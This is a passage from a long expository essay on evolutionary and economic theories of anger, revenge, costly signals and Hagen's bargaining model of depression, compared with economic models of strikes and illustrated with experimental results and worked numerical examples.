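An honest signal can survive if it is a costly signal, meaning one that people believe because a faker would find it too hard to produce or would lose too much by producing it. Frank's blush is hard to fake because few people can blush on purpose. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and predictive emotions*, cite research indicating that emotional displays are usually involuntary and that very expressive behaviour is difficult to imitate. The loss can also come later. A liar loses nothing by making a promise, they point out, but people who discover the lie may punish him or refuse to deal with him again, and he can lose more than he gained.

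Neither protection has to be perfect, as long as real anger still brings greater benefits than fake anger after subtracting these losses. Experiments are needed to test whether it does.

### Whether people can read each other

The best-known test is by Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993). Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour, then played a prisoner's dilemma in private and predicted what each partner would do. Players cooperated in about 74 percent of all choices and defected in the other 26 percent. Predictions of cooperation were correct about 81 percent of the time, and predictions of defection were correct about 57 percent of the time, roughly twice the overall defection rate.

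So the participants had clearly learned something about each other, but it's hard to say how much. They were useful judges of whom to distrust, but by these figures their predictions were right in about 76 percent of cases overall, and someone who predicted cooperation every time would have been right in 74 percent. The experiment also doesn't show that they were reading emotions, because half an hour of talk reveals a good deal besides a person's face. *Altruists with Green Beards* reported that predicting better than chance doesn't guarantee that cooperative players earn more.

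Smiles seem to carry some of the information about whether someone will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment that Reed and DeScioli describe, the researchers coded players' facial movements from video and separated felt smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes, from more contrived ones. Both kinds were associated with cooperation. If only involuntary expressions were honest, we would expect the association to be stronger for felt smiles. Perhaps people who intend to cooperate also try harder to look friendly.

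Television game shows have provided a test with larger sums. On the American show *Friend or Foe*, two contestants who have won money together each decide privately whether to share it or try to take it all. If both try to take it, neither gets anything. On the British version, *Split or Steal*, the prize is sometimes over £100,000, and the pair first talk face to face for 30 seconds. Kalay and colleagues found in 2003 that the two contestants' choices on *Friend or Foe* were significantly correlated, and Winter and colleagues built their model with errors to explain this. Reciprocal players who can partly read each other would produce this correlation, but so would contestants who are persuaded by a good argument, or who got on well or badly earlier in the show.

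An experimenter can check whether someone cooperates, but testing whether people can read anger is harder because a person's refusal point shows only when someone makes an offer below it. The angry-face experiment by Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014) didn't test this, because every video showed the same actress, so proposers had no real differences in temper to detect.

The actress's angry expression in the earlier experiment made her larger demand more effective, but faked anger doesn't always work. In *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations* (2013), Côté, Hideg and van Kleef distinguished surface acting, in which a negotiator only puts on an angry expression, from deep acting, in which the negotiator tries to feel angry first. The other side demanded more from negotiators who used surface acting than from those who kept a neutral expression, apparently because they trusted them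 less. They demanded less from negotiators who used deep acting. The actress had trained to produce a genuine angry expression, which may be why hers worked.

If this result is right, convincingly faked anger is closer to real anger than the calculation above assumed. A negotiator who has worked herself into a rage may really reject the $3, in which case she is no longer bluffing. She still has an advantage over someone with a bad temper, because she can choose when to get angry.

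### Promises and apologies without a face

People often trust each other without seeing each other's expressions. Schniter and Sheremeta studied 229 pairs of strangers who sat in separate cubicles and dealt with each other only by computer. One person in each pair, the trustee, first promised to return a certain number of dollars. The other, the investor, could then keep $5 or give it up so that the trustee received $20. The trustee could then return any amount from nothing to the full $20, regardless of the promise.

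About 95 percent of trustees promised more than $5, and investors trusted 87 percent of those who did. Of all the trustees who received the money, 88.5 percent returned more than $5 and 81 percent returned at least what they had promised. Investors were right to trust in most cases, but this didn't show any skill at spotting cheats, because almost everyone had made a similar promise.

The participants then rated their emotions on a scale from 1 to 5 and learned, to their surprise, that they would play again with the same partner. Trustees who had broken a promise felt guiltier the more they had held back. The fitted line gives a guilt rating of about 1.2 for someone who returned exactly what they promised and about 2.6 for someone who fell $10 short.

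Before the second game, the trustees could send a typed message. Guiltier trustees were more likely to apologise. Those who had cheated their partner wrote about 19 words on average, compared with about 6 for those who had treated their partner well. The messages seem to have helped, since the odds that an investor would trust again were about seven times higher if the trustee had written anything, after allowing for the investor's feelings, the result of the first game and the new promise.

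The important question for Frank's theory is whether guilt made people more honest the next time, and the evidence for this is weaker. Schniter and Sheremeta report that emotions were more closely related to later behaviour among people who had kept their promises than among those who had broken them. So an apology could win back an investor's trust without reliably showing that the trustee had reformed. The emotions were also self-reported, and investors never saw the ratings.

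### Whether reputation could do the same work

The *p*, *x* and *m* calculation applies however proposers learn a woman's refusal point. One might know it because his cousin once offered her $3. Suppose proposers who have only her face to go on read her correctly half the time, which is too seldom for her temper to benefit her. If 40 percent of proposers have heard about her and know exactly what she will accept, proposers overall are right 70 percent of the time, which is often enough for her temper to benefit her. In a village where everyone talks, proposers may hardly need to read faces.

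A reputation is harder to fake than a facial expression, because a person has to turn down real offers to earn one. But a reputation doesn't help among strangers or people who have just moved, and facial expressions may be most useful there.

But if rejecting low offers benefits a person mostly through her reputation, she may not need anger. Turning down $3 costs her $3 today, but if later proposers hear about it and offer her $5 instead of $3, she recovers the loss in two deals. A calm person who thought ahead would reject the $3 too. Anger would still help someone who discounts the future too heavily, as guilt does in Frank's account of temptation, but it would serve more as a substitute for patience than as a way of making threats credible.

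The two explanations predict different behaviour when nobody else will hear about the deal. The calm woman should then take the $3, while the angry one should still reject it. Many people in anonymous one-shot experiments reject low offers, which seems to favour anger. *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* argues against theories based on reputation on the grounds that they can explain such behaviour only as a mistake, in which people carry a habit from repeated dealings into the laboratory.

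Getting angry in a one-time, unobserved dealing may not be much of a mistake, though. Schniter and Sheremeta point to work suggesting that selection could have favoured people who cooperate even when they expect never to meet again, since such people often do meet again. Huck and Oechssler make a related point that people who have acquired a preference for vengeance will act on it even where it doesn't help them. If unobserved, one-time dealings were rare during human evolution, people who got angry in those as readily as in any others would have suffered little harm from it.

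## Anger in bargaining

A responder who turns down $3 in an anonymous game would rather get nothing than accept the offer, but we can't tell from her refusal what purpose her anger serves. Researchers have proposed three main answers.

On the commitment account of Schelling, Hirshleifer and Frank, anger fixes a refusal, and people who foresee the refusal offer more.

The psychologists Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides think people get angry to bargain for better treatment. *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) sets out and tests their recalibrational theory. According to the theory, an offence reveals that the offender gives too little weight to the angry person's welfare, and the anger pushes the offender to give it more.

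A third account is that revenge deters harm. In *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak argue that humans have an evolved system for revenge, which persisted because it made both offenders and onlookers expect to gain less by harming the avenger.

| | Commitment | Recalibration | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What anger changes | The angry person's own willingness to settle | The weight the offender gives to her welfare | What offenders and onlookers expect to gain by harming her |
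| When it helps her | Before the offer, if others foresee it | After the offence, mostly through argument | After the offence, through retaliation |
| What should end it | Nothing that comes cheap to the offender | A sign that he now gives her more weight | Retaliation, or good reason to think he won't do it again |
| Refusing when nobody will find out | Should still happen | Achieves nothing | Achieves nothing |

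The accounts overlap, and one outburst could have all three effects. But the accounts make different predictions about what provokes anger and what calms it, so experiments can help distinguish them.

### The welfare trade-off ratio

Suppose a man can gain a benefit *b* by doing something that reduces his neighbour's welfare by *c*. His welfare trade-off ratio towards her, *w*, is the weight he gives her welfare relative to his own when the two conflict. He forgoes the benefit when *b* is less than *w* times *c*.

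Suppose playing the drums at midnight is worth $40 to him and costs her $100 in lost sleep. If his *w* is 0.5, he counts her loss as $50 and doesn't play. If it is 0.3, he counts her loss as $30 and plays. She can't observe his *w*, but once she hears the drums, she knows it is at most 40/100, or 0.4. If she thinks she is entitled to 0.5, she gets angry.

Now suppose he has an audition in the morning and the practice is worth $90 to him. She loses just as much sleep, but she can infer only that his *w* is no higher than 0.9, which is no evidence that he undervalues her. The theory therefore predicts that she'll be less angry when he gains more. Equity theory, an older account in which anger is a response to unequal outcomes, predicts the opposite, because the gap between them is wider when he gains $90.

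A man's ratio is usually high towards his children and close friends and low towards strangers, and it can be negative towards an enemy he would hurt even at a loss to himself. It also depends on the other person's bargaining power. A neighbour who looks after his cat can stop doing so, and a neighbour twice his size can frighten him, so either can expect more consideration than someone who can neither help nor harm him.

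Sell and colleagues use the theory to explain several ordinary features of anger. Angry people approach the offender and demand to know why he did it. They argue far more often than they hit anyone, and when they do become violent, they usually start with displays and stop if the offender backs down. An apology often ends the matter even if the offender offers no compensation.

The calming effect of apologies is awkward for the commitment account. If the drummer knows that saying sorry in the morning will calm her, her temper gives him little reason to keep quiet at midnight. Sell and colleagues think an apology works as a sign that the offender has changed, though in Schniter and Sheremeta's experiment it wasn't a reliable one.

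### What makes people angry

If anger is a way of bargaining, people with more bargaining power should get angry more readily, because their anger is more likely to work. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides tested this in 2009 with American college students. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* reports that the men with greater upper-body strength were more prone to anger, felt more entitled to good treatment, had fought more and said they won more of their conflicts. Among the women, physical attractiveness rather than strength was associated with all of these except fighting. Among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, stronger people of both sexes had a reputation among their peers for being angrier.

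The commitment account doesn't obviously predict this. A weak person who would retaliate at any cost gains from being known for it, perhaps more than a strong person whom others already treat carefully. The recalibrational theory predicts it directly, since anger without the power to harm others may fail or provoke retaliation, as *Strength is negatively associated with depression* points out. But these are correlations, and strong men may have learned that losing their temper gets results.

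The 2017 paper tested the triggers of anger in 23 experiments, with people in the United States, Australia, Romania, India and Turkey and among the Shuar, who hunt and farm in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In one story, a classmate who needs to make a call to save a winning lottery ticket pushes in front of the reader at a pay phone, and the reader misses a bus. The ticket was worth $1,000 in the version some American readers saw and $5 in the version others saw, and the story was otherwise the same.

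Readers were angrier when the classmate had done it for the small prize. The difference was significant in all five countries where people read this story, and ranged from 0.39 standard deviations in Romania to about 1.2 in the United States. The Shuar instead heard about a visitor who borrowed something without asking, a cooking pot in the women's version and a chainsaw in the men's. Women were angrier when the visitor had used the pot to brew a drink for her husband than when she had brewed it for the president of the Shuar Federation. Men were about equally angry whether the visitor had cut firewood or cleared a tree that was blocking the truck home. Sell and colleagues suspect they underestimated how much firewood is worth to people who cook on wood fires.

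In another story, a prankster hides a slug in a lunch bag on a class trip. Readers were angrier if he knew whose lunch it was, by between 0.63 and 2.6 standard deviations. According to the recalibrational theory, a prankster who doesn't know whom he is hurting reveals little about how much he values that person. Sell and colleagues add that this reaction is hard to explain as a copy of a social norm, since outsiders tend to judge offenders more harshly when they pick victims at random, and courts are more likely to convict such offenders.

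In the remaining experiments, people imagined a quarrel. Those who imagined having wronged someone preferred to argue that the harm was small, that they had gained a lot, or that they hadn't known whom it would affect. Those who imagined being the victim said the same arguments would make them less angry. Ratings of opposite arguments differed much more here, by up to eight standard deviations, but everyone rated the opposites side by side, which may have exaggerated the differences.

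These results are hard to reconcile with equity theory, and similar answers from such different societies make it less likely that each culture invents its own rules for anger. The results are weaker evidence for the rest of the recalibrational theory, because anyone who believes that a good excuse makes an offence more forgivable would have predicted the lottery result. All the offences were also imaginary, and nobody measured whether a victim's anger made an offender value her more afterwards, which is the purpose of anger according to the theory.

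### Revenge and its audience

McCullough and colleagues compare the desire for revenge to a cough, which is unpleasant but part of the body's defences. They note that therapists and philosophers have often treated the desire for revenge as a kind of illness, with forgiveness as the cure. They define revenge as a response to harm that comes from a system selected for deterring further harm. By this definition, revenge needn't deter anyone on a particular occasion, as when a driver screams at a stranger on the motorway.

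Revenge deters an offender only if it makes him expect retaliation the next time he offends. Suppose a thief gains 2 from each theft and his victim then makes him lose 3. He ends up 1 worse off, but stopping now won't recover that loss. He will stop stealing from her only if he thinks the chance that she will retaliate next time is above two thirds.

Revenge can be worthwhile if it deters onlookers, even when deterring the thief alone wouldn't justify it. If a victim loses 2 by retaliating and 1 from each theft, retaliating to prevent one more theft by the same thief leaves her 1 worse off. If it also deters three onlookers who would each have robbed her once, she ends up 2 better off.

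McCullough and colleagues use two forms of the welfare trade-off ratio that Tooby, Cosmides and others had already distinguished. The intrinsic ratio is the regard a person has for someone even when she could never find out how he behaved, while the monitored ratio is the regard he shows because she might find out and respond. For example, a man may be careful around a colleague he fears but disparage her in private. McCullough and colleagues argue that revenge raises the monitored ratio by making people wary of harming the avenger, even if they don't like her any better.

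They describe several experiments that support deterrence. In a 1977 experiment, undergraduate men wrote essays, received insulting reviews and returned the next day to give the reviewer what they thought were electric shocks. Those who expected to swap places with him afterwards gave weaker shocks. In five studies of pairs who dealt with each other 250 times, partners rewarded each other more when they punished in response to being punished or denied a reward, and less when they punished regardless of what the other had done.

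The evidence on audiences is less consistent. An argument between two men in the street is twice as likely to become violent when a third person is present. In some laboratory studies, people retaliate more if an audience has seen them provoked, but other studies have found no such effect. An audience effect would also fit Fessler and Quintelier's view that angry people stake their reputations in public, so these results don't distinguish deterrence from commitment.

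Because revenge can destroy a useful relationship, McCullough and colleagues propose a second system, for forgiveness, that holds revenge back when the offender is valuable and unlikely to offend again. This seems sensible, but it weakens the threat of revenge against the people closest to the avenger. In the orchard example, the aunt forgave her nephew only one time in four, and that was enough to lose his help.

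### Disappointed expectations

The economists Pierpaolo Battigalli, Martin Dufwenberg and Alec Smith developed a formal model of frustration and anger that gives an exact rule for when a responder will reject an offer, which neither the welfare trade-off ratio nor the revenge system does. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) extends the model to spoken threats.

In the model, a person is frustrated when the most she can still get is less than she expected, and her frustration is the size of that gap. If things have gone as well as she expected or better, it is zero. Frustration makes her value the other person's losses, so that an outcome is worth

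own money − θ × frustration × the other person's money,

where θ measures how prone she is to anger.

Suppose a responder expected $5 of a $10 sum and the proposer offers $2. Her frustration is 5 − 2 = 3. Accepting gives her $2 and leaves the proposer with $8, so it is worth 2 − θ × 3 × 8 = 2 − 24θ to her. Rejecting leaves both with nothing and is worth 0, so she rejects if θ is greater than 1/12, or about 0.083.

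With a θ of 0.1, each dollar the proposer gets bothers her as much as losing 30 cents of her own. Rejecting the offer costs her $2 and him $8, or 25 cents for each dollar he loses, so she considers rejecting worthwhile. In recalibrational theory, her own ratio towards him has temporarily fallen to −0.3.

A person can accept an offer on one occasion and reject the same offer on another, because her frustration depends on what she expected. The table gives the θ above which she rejects the offer.

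| Offer | If she expected $5 | If she expected $3 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| $2 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| $3 | 0.21 | Always accepts |
| $4 | 0.67 | Always accepts |

A responder with a θ of 0.1 turns down $2 if she expected half, but takes it if she expected only $3. The commitment account treats a person's refusal point as part of their character, but in the frustration model it also depends on recent experience. People used to fair offers will reject unfair ones and so keep receiving fair ones, while people used to bad treatment stop resisting it, even if both groups have the same temper.

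The model seems too simple. A worker whose boss has kept back part of her wages every month for a year fully expects it to happen again, so her frustration in the model is zero, but she may well be furious. The recalibrational theory explains her anger better because it ties anger to the gap between how the boss treats her and what she feels entitled to, not what she predicts. The formula also leaves out who caused the disappointment and why. Missing the bus is equally disappointing whether the classmate's lottery ticket is worth five dollars or a thousand, yet readers of that story weren't equally angry. A version of the model in which anger depended on blame might explain this.

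### How an announced threat can become credible

In the standard theory, announcing a threat doesn't make it credible if the speaker can back down without penalty. This is why Schelling's buyer needed his $5,000 bet. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that an angry person's threat may be credible without one.

In one of their games, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab, which gives her $17 and leaves him $3. If she grabs, he can accept the $3 or punish her by reducing both payoffs to zero. If he expected her to grab, he isn't frustrated, so he accepts. If he expected her to share, he is left with $10 less than he expected. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him, where θ measures his temper, and he punishes her if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. When his temper is at least that strong, two patterns are stable. Either she grabs and he accepts,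 or she shares because he would punish her for grabbing.

Suppose he first tells her that he will punish a grab, and she believes him. She will then share, and if he knows that she believes him, he will expect his $13. If she grabs anyway, he will get $10 less than he expected and be angry enough to punish her. The threat becomes credible because it raises his own expectations. But this works only if she believes it, and the model also allows both players to ignore the message.

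To test the idea, Dufwenberg and colleagues ran 16 sessions with 294 people. Each person played 20 rounds, with a randomly drawn partner in each. Some rounds used a longer version of the game in which the first player had to grab twice. In half the sessions, the second player could send a message of up to 140 characters, and more than half of the messages contained threats. First players shared in 58 percent of rounds in those sessions and 41 percent in the others.

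| | After a threat | After any other message |
|---|---|---|
| First player shared | 66% | 46% |
| Second player punished a grab | 43% | 18% |

The second row is harder to interpret because second players chose whether to make a threat. Someone who already intends to punish has a reason to say so, and people who sent more threats also said they were more willing to punish unfair offers. The association in that row held after adjusting for stable differences between people, but the same person may still have sent threats in the rounds where they were most determined to punish. Across all rounds, second players punished about 30 percent of grabs, whether or not messages were possible.

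The players' stated beliefs are better evidence for the frustration model. Second players who had more strongly expected their partner to share were more likely to punish a grab, even after controlling for whether they had made a threat. This is hard to explain if people care only about money or equal shares, because a failed expectation doesn't change the amount of money or how it is split. The link disappeared once the analysis included the second players' stated plans, but this may only mean that the plans already reflected their expectations.

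Two other results show the limits of anger as a commitment. When first players grabbed despite a threat, second players failed to punish them 57 percent of the time. In the shorter game without messages, second players punished about 65 percent of grabs when punishing cost them $1 and about 8 percent when it cost $5. The frustration model predicts this fall, because a second player needs a higher θ to punish at a larger cost. A first player who knows roughly what revenge would cost her partner can therefore guess when it is safe to grab.

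### When people give way to anger

In that experiment, people who made threats said what they would do. An angry remark is vaguer, so other people have to work out what it implies. Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead studied this in 2004 by having participants negotiate by computer and read messages suggesting that their opponent was angry, happy or neither. Participants conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. They seemed to treat anger as information about the opponent's limit, since they judged that an angry opponent wouldn't settle for much less. Anger no longer had this effect when the opponent had already made large concessions.

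This result favours the commitment account over the other two. People conceded because they inferred from the anger what offers the opponent would refuse, as proposers do in the models of Frank and Hirshleifer. They ignored the anger when the opponent's behaviour contradicted it. Nothing suggests that they cared more about the opponent's welfare.

Eric van Dijk, van Kleef and two colleagues found in 2008 that anger can also backfire. Participants who had the chance to mislead their opponent about what was at stake were more inclined to do so if the opponent was angry. They also offered an angry opponent less when a rejection would do the participants themselves little harm. These findings fit well with the distinction between monitored and intrinsic regard. Anger seems to have raised participants' monitored regard for the opponent, which lasted only as long as the opponent could detect bad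 treatment and punish it. If anger had raised their intrinsic regard, as a strong reading of the recalibrational theory suggests, they should have been more honest with an angry opponent.

Anger has another disadvantage if opponents can provoke it on purpose. In 2014, Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas had people compete either in a test of physical strength or in a game that called for careful thought. Anger improved performance in the strength test and harmed it in the game. People who could anger their opponent beforehand did so more often when anger would make the opponent play worse. In the models of commitment, others respond to a person's predictable temper by treating her better, but someone who knows what will enrage her can also use that knowledge against her.

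### Refusals that send a message, and refusals that can't

Responders in ultimatum games often reject offers below 40 percent of the total. They do so much less often if they think the offer comes from a computer, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. A simple dislike of small shares can't explain this difference, but all three accounts can, since a computer has no opinion of the responder to change and nothing to fear from her.

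Some responders seem to reject offers in order to tell the proposer something. In a 2005 experiment by Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser, responders were less likely to reject unfair offers when they could write to the proposer at no cost. They may have wanted the proposer to know what they thought of him, or writing may have relieved their feelings. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* describes an attempt to separate these explanations in a prisoner's dilemma where players could punish a partner. People punished less if they could tell the partner how they felt, but not if they could only express it privately.

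This is good evidence for the recalibrational theory, which holds that anger is mainly a way to get a message across to the offender. But if a rude note can replace a rejection, the angry responder has a weaker bargaining position, because a proposer who doesn't mind rude notes can safely offer less.

Refusals that do nothing to the proposer are the hardest to explain by recalibration or deterrence. Economists study them with the impunity game, in which a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share while the proposer keeps his. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found in 2009 that some people still reject unfair offers in this game, even in a private version where the proposer never learns of the rejection. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* concludes that such rejections probably don't come from a wish to enforce a social norm and suggests that people want to send a message that they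 will have no part in an unfair deal, though no message can reach the proposer in the private version. Yamagishi and colleagues took their results as support for emotional commitment, since anger that makes a person ignore consequences should make her refuse even when refusing is useless.

*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* reports contrary evidence from a later experiment. It compared the two games without telling proposers which one they were in, so that offers would be similar in both. Responders rejected 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 percent in the impunity game. Most of the rejections therefore depended on responders being able to reduce the proposer's payoff. The paper treats this result as a refutation of the emotional commitment account.

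That verdict is right about Yamagishi's version of the account, in which anger commits a person to refusing as such, but too strong for Hirshleifer's, in which anger is a willingness to accept a loss in order to retaliate. In the frustration model, a responder in an impunity game who expected $5 and was offered $2 gets 2 − 24θ from accepting and 0 − 24θ from rejecting, because the proposer keeps his $8 either way. She is $2 better off accepting, however angry she is. So if anger works like this, she should reject in the ultimatum game and accept in the impunity game, as most people in the later experiment seem to have done. The model can't explain the remaining 6.5 percent, or the people in Yamagishi's experiments.

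Some refusals may also have more to do with self-respect than with rage. Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010), in *I'm Worth More than That*, found that people who tended to have positive feelings, and few negative ones, rejected more unfair offers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people rejected such offers because they couldn't control their negative feelings. Dunn and colleagues suggest that people with this temperament think they deserve better. That is close to the sense of entitlement in the recalibrational theory, and it could explain why a few people refuse an insulting offer even in private. However, *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* used anonymous games to argue that negative feelings can be enough to produce a refusal, so refusals may have more than one cause.

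### Whether anger is one mechanism

All three accounts treat anger as a single thing with a function, which some psychologists doubt. Supporters of constructed-emotion theories, such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, hold that people assemble each episode of emotion from more general mental processes, using concepts learned from their culture. On this view, "anger" is a label for varied episodes that share no common expression or bodily state. For example, one angry person shouts, another goes quiet and a third smiles.

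The psychologist Agnes Moors also rejects emotions as a scientific category, but she explains emotional behaviour by a general process in which a person weighs how much each possible action would achieve and how likely it is to succeed. Anger and fear feel urgent because they serve goals so important that few others can override them.

Sznycer, Cosmides and Tooby, replying to Moors in *Adaptationism Carves Emotions at Their Functional Joints*, agree with many of her observations, including that everyday words for emotions can mislead and that facial expressions vary. They say a person may look angry at both an unfaithful lover and a friend who failed to return a favour, though the two discoveries set off different systems. They define an emotion as a program that coordinates many other processes to deal with a problem our ancestors faced repeatedly. Fear of a predator, for example, sharpens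 hearing, brings escape routes to mind and shuts down any interest in food or sex.

Sznycer and colleagues expect people to share such a program but behave differently in different circumstances. Whether a man confronts someone who has insulted him, for example, should depend on how strong he is, how dangerous the other man looks and whether there is a way out. The researchers argue that Moors's general process is too vague to yield specific predictions, whereas asking what problem anger solved led to predictions about strength and the offender's benefit.

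Their approach has produced testable predictions, as they say. But if one flexible program can produce nearly any variation in behaviour, variation is hardly evidence against it, so the evidence has to come from regularities as specific as the lottery result. Their concession about lovers and friends also creates a problem, because if several systems can produce an angry face, the one behind a reader's annoyance at a queue-jumper may not be the one that makes a responder reject $2. Findings about the first may then not apply to the second.

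The commitment account depends less on whether a woman's refusals of low offers come from an evolved program or from something she learned at home. A proposer who expects her to refuse will offer her more in either case. The account requires only that he can predict her refusals and that she can't talk herself out of them when the time comes. Moors's view is harder to reconcile with the second condition, because a person who is only pursuing an important goal should give it up once it gets too expensive. Many of the second players for whom revenge cost $5 seem to have given it up.

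## Depression as a strike

Anger is of little use to someone who can't risk a fight. A new mother whose husband leaves all the baby's care to her may be weaker than he is and unable to support herself without him, so neither shouting at him nor threatening to leave will help much. But he wants the child to thrive, and for that he needs her. Edward Hagen proposes in his bargaining model that major depression leads people in this position to withhold what they do for others until the others give more help.

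In *Depression as bargaining*, Hagen (2002) accepts that ordinary sadness works like physical pain, by drawing a person's attention to something harmful, rather than like a strike. But that doesn't explain the severe symptoms. A mother who is unhappy about her marriage would still benefit from eating, seeing friends and keeping up her work, yet in major depression she may lose interest in all of them. Psychiatrists diagnose major depression when someone has at least five of nine symptoms within two weeks, including either depressed mood or a loss of interest in almost everything. Of these symptoms, Hagen compares loss of interest most directly to a strike.

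### From misfortune to withdrawal

The model begins with a misfortune that increases what a person needs from others. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* points out that trouble facing a whole group usually brings its members together, while trouble facing one member can put her in conflict with the others. A widow, for example, loses her husband's work as well as his companionship. She has to replace that work with help from relatives, and the more help she asks for, the less they would have left for their own families.

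If her family gives her enough help, the model predicts grief but no strike. If they refuse, and she can neither force them nor manage without them, she loses interest in the things she normally does for them. She stops cooking for her parents and minding her sister's children. This leaves them worse off too, and at some point they lose more by going without her than they would by helping her. When they help, her interest returns, and the family carries on under terms that suit her better.

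Hagen (1999), in *The functions of postpartum depression*, developed the strike argument for mothers of newborns, who remain his main example. A mother who loses interest in her baby puts the baby at risk, and because the father and both families also value the baby, they have a reason to do more.

The longer they expect her to stay depressed without their help, the stronger their reason to help. Suppose the husband would lose 4 units of time and comfort a week by taking over the nights, and loses 6 a week from his wife's withdrawal. If he thinks she'll stay depressed until he helps, he should help right away. If he thinks she'll recover by herself in ten weeks, he would lose 60 by waiting and 208 by taking over the nights for a year, so he waits. He gives way only if he expects the depression to last more than about 35 weeks without his help.

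That is longer than most depressions last. *Credible sadness, coercive sadness* (Hagen and Syme, 2021) cites a general-population survey in which half of major depressive episodes ended within six months and about three quarters within a year. Going by these numbers, a well-informed husband would often do better to wait. But some of those episodes may have ended because someone gave in, so the survey doesn't show how long a depression lasts when no one gives in.

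### Who could gain from withdrawing

A person's withdrawal can hurt her partners only if she is valuable to them and hard to replace. If the husband's mother would take over his wife's work and leave him only 3 a week worse off, he would lose less from his wife's withdrawal than the 4 he would give up by helping. In a passage that Econlib quotes from his 2003 chapter, Hagen argues that during human evolution mothers, fathers and other relatives could hardly have raised children without each other, so abandoning one another would have hurt everyone. The model fits a modern workplace less well, because an employer can often dismiss a depressed worker and hire someone else.

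A strike also requires a real conflict. If a husband would gladly help once he saw his wife struggling, she only needs to ask, and Hagen and Syme think that tears and sad faces are enough between people who trust each other.

Finally, she must be unable to fight or leave. Hagen suggests that she might be unable to leave because each partner controls something the others can't do without, or because the others punish anyone who goes. A woman who is free to end an unwanted pregnancy doesn't need to bargain over it. He therefore expected depression after birth to be linked to fear that an abortion would damage the marriage, but only among mothers who hadn't planned or wanted the child.

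These conditions are hard to reconcile, because a family that can't replace a woman has good reason to keep her content before she becomes depressed. Hagen (2003), in *The Bargaining Model of Depression*, describes powerful people who benefit from someone's efforts while she gains nothing from her work. This could continue if they didn't realise how badly off she was or didn't expect her ever to stop.

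### Proving need and imposing a cost

Washington State University's *Depression and other mental health issues in evolutionary perspective*, a summary of Hagen's research, lists a costly signal of need and a strike as two related functions of major depression.

Hagen and Syme illustrate the signal with a widow who asks her sister for regular childcare. The sister can't tell from the request whether the widow is desperate or could afford to pay someone, because the widow would welcome free childcare either way. Suppose the childcare is worth 10 to the widow in both cases. If she is coping well, she loses 15 by withdrawing from work and home, because she gives up a good income and good prospects. If she isn't coping, she loses only 6, because her efforts were bringing in little. Withdrawing therefore benefits her only if she isn't coping, so a sister who sees her withdraw can believe that she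 needs help. The signal would fail if the childcare were worth 20, because the widow would then gain by withdrawing even if she were coping well.

A strike can work even if the sister has no doubt about how bad things are. She might still prefer to spend her afternoons on something else, and give in only because the widow has stopped doing something the sister relies on.

If depression is a signal, it should ease once people believe it, and it should be unnecessary when the trouble is obvious, as with a broken leg. If it is a strike, it should continue until help arrives, even if people already believe the trouble is real. A signal could also win help from a sister who cares about the widow but gets nothing from her, whereas a strike could not.

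Hagen and Syme extend the argument to suicidal thoughts and behaviour. They propose that a tendency to become suicidal may have persisted because other people recognised it as a sign of serious need, not because selection favoured death itself. This is a disputed hypothesis about natural selection, not a claim about what any suicidal person intends. It doesn't justify treating such a person as a bargainer or withholding care, and anyone with suicidal thoughts needs help promptly, whatever the evolutionary explanation.

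### Why strikes happen at all

Economists have long found strikes hard to explain. During a strike, workers lose wages and the firm loses output, yet the strike usually ends in an agreement. If both sides could foresee that agreement, they could sign it on the first day and avoid the loss. John Hicks concluded in 1932 that most strikes result from faulty negotiation. The same argument applies to the couple with the baby. If the husband will take over the nights after three months of his wife's depression, both would be better off if he did it now.

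The most common answer is that one side knows something the other can't check. In the model in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992), the union doesn't know how much the firm can pay. Any firm would say it can't pay much, so the union can't rely on the claim. But a firm with a lot to lose from a stoppage would rather settle at once for a high wage, while one with less to lose would rather sit through a strike and settle for a low wage. The union therefore learns how much the firm can pay from how long the firm holds out.

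*Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) reviews the objections to this kind of model. A struggling firm could open its books to its workers, and workers who see its daily operations may already have a fair idea of how it is doing. The model may suit depression better than strikes in this respect, because a wife has no records that would show her husband how she feels, although he sees far more of her than a union sees of a firm's finances.

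Another objection is that a union free to revise its demands at any moment will keep lowering them. The strike then ends almost as soon as it begins, and the firm gets nearly everything. To explain a long strike, economists have to explain why the union can't lower its demands faster. A depressed person can't cheer up at will, so her mood could cause the delay. But her mood would have to lift fairly soon after her husband started helping, or he would have little to gain from giving in.

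*Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1989) showed that strikes can happen even when neither side has secrets. In each period of the model, the union decides whether to strike or keep working at the old wage. Many patterns of offers and strikes can sustain themselves, some better for the union and some better for the firm. If each side expects that making a generous early offer would move them to the pattern it likes least, neither makes one, and the strike continues. A couple could get stuck in the same way if each partner believed that giving in first would mean giving in for the rest of the marriage.

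Chun and colleagues find these strategies hard to believe and say the model allows so many outcomes that it predicts almost nothing. The clearest lesson they draw is that strikes can last longer when the old wage is low and the firm is profitable. For depression, this would mean that the longest episodes could occur when a person gets little from a relationship that produces a lot, though brief episodes or none would also fit the model.

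### What a depression could reveal

In Cramton and Tracy's model, a strike reveals something about the employer, whereas for Hagen it mostly reveals something about the workers. He and Syme argue that well-paid workers can't afford to strike but badly paid workers lose little by it, so a strike is credible evidence that pay is too low.

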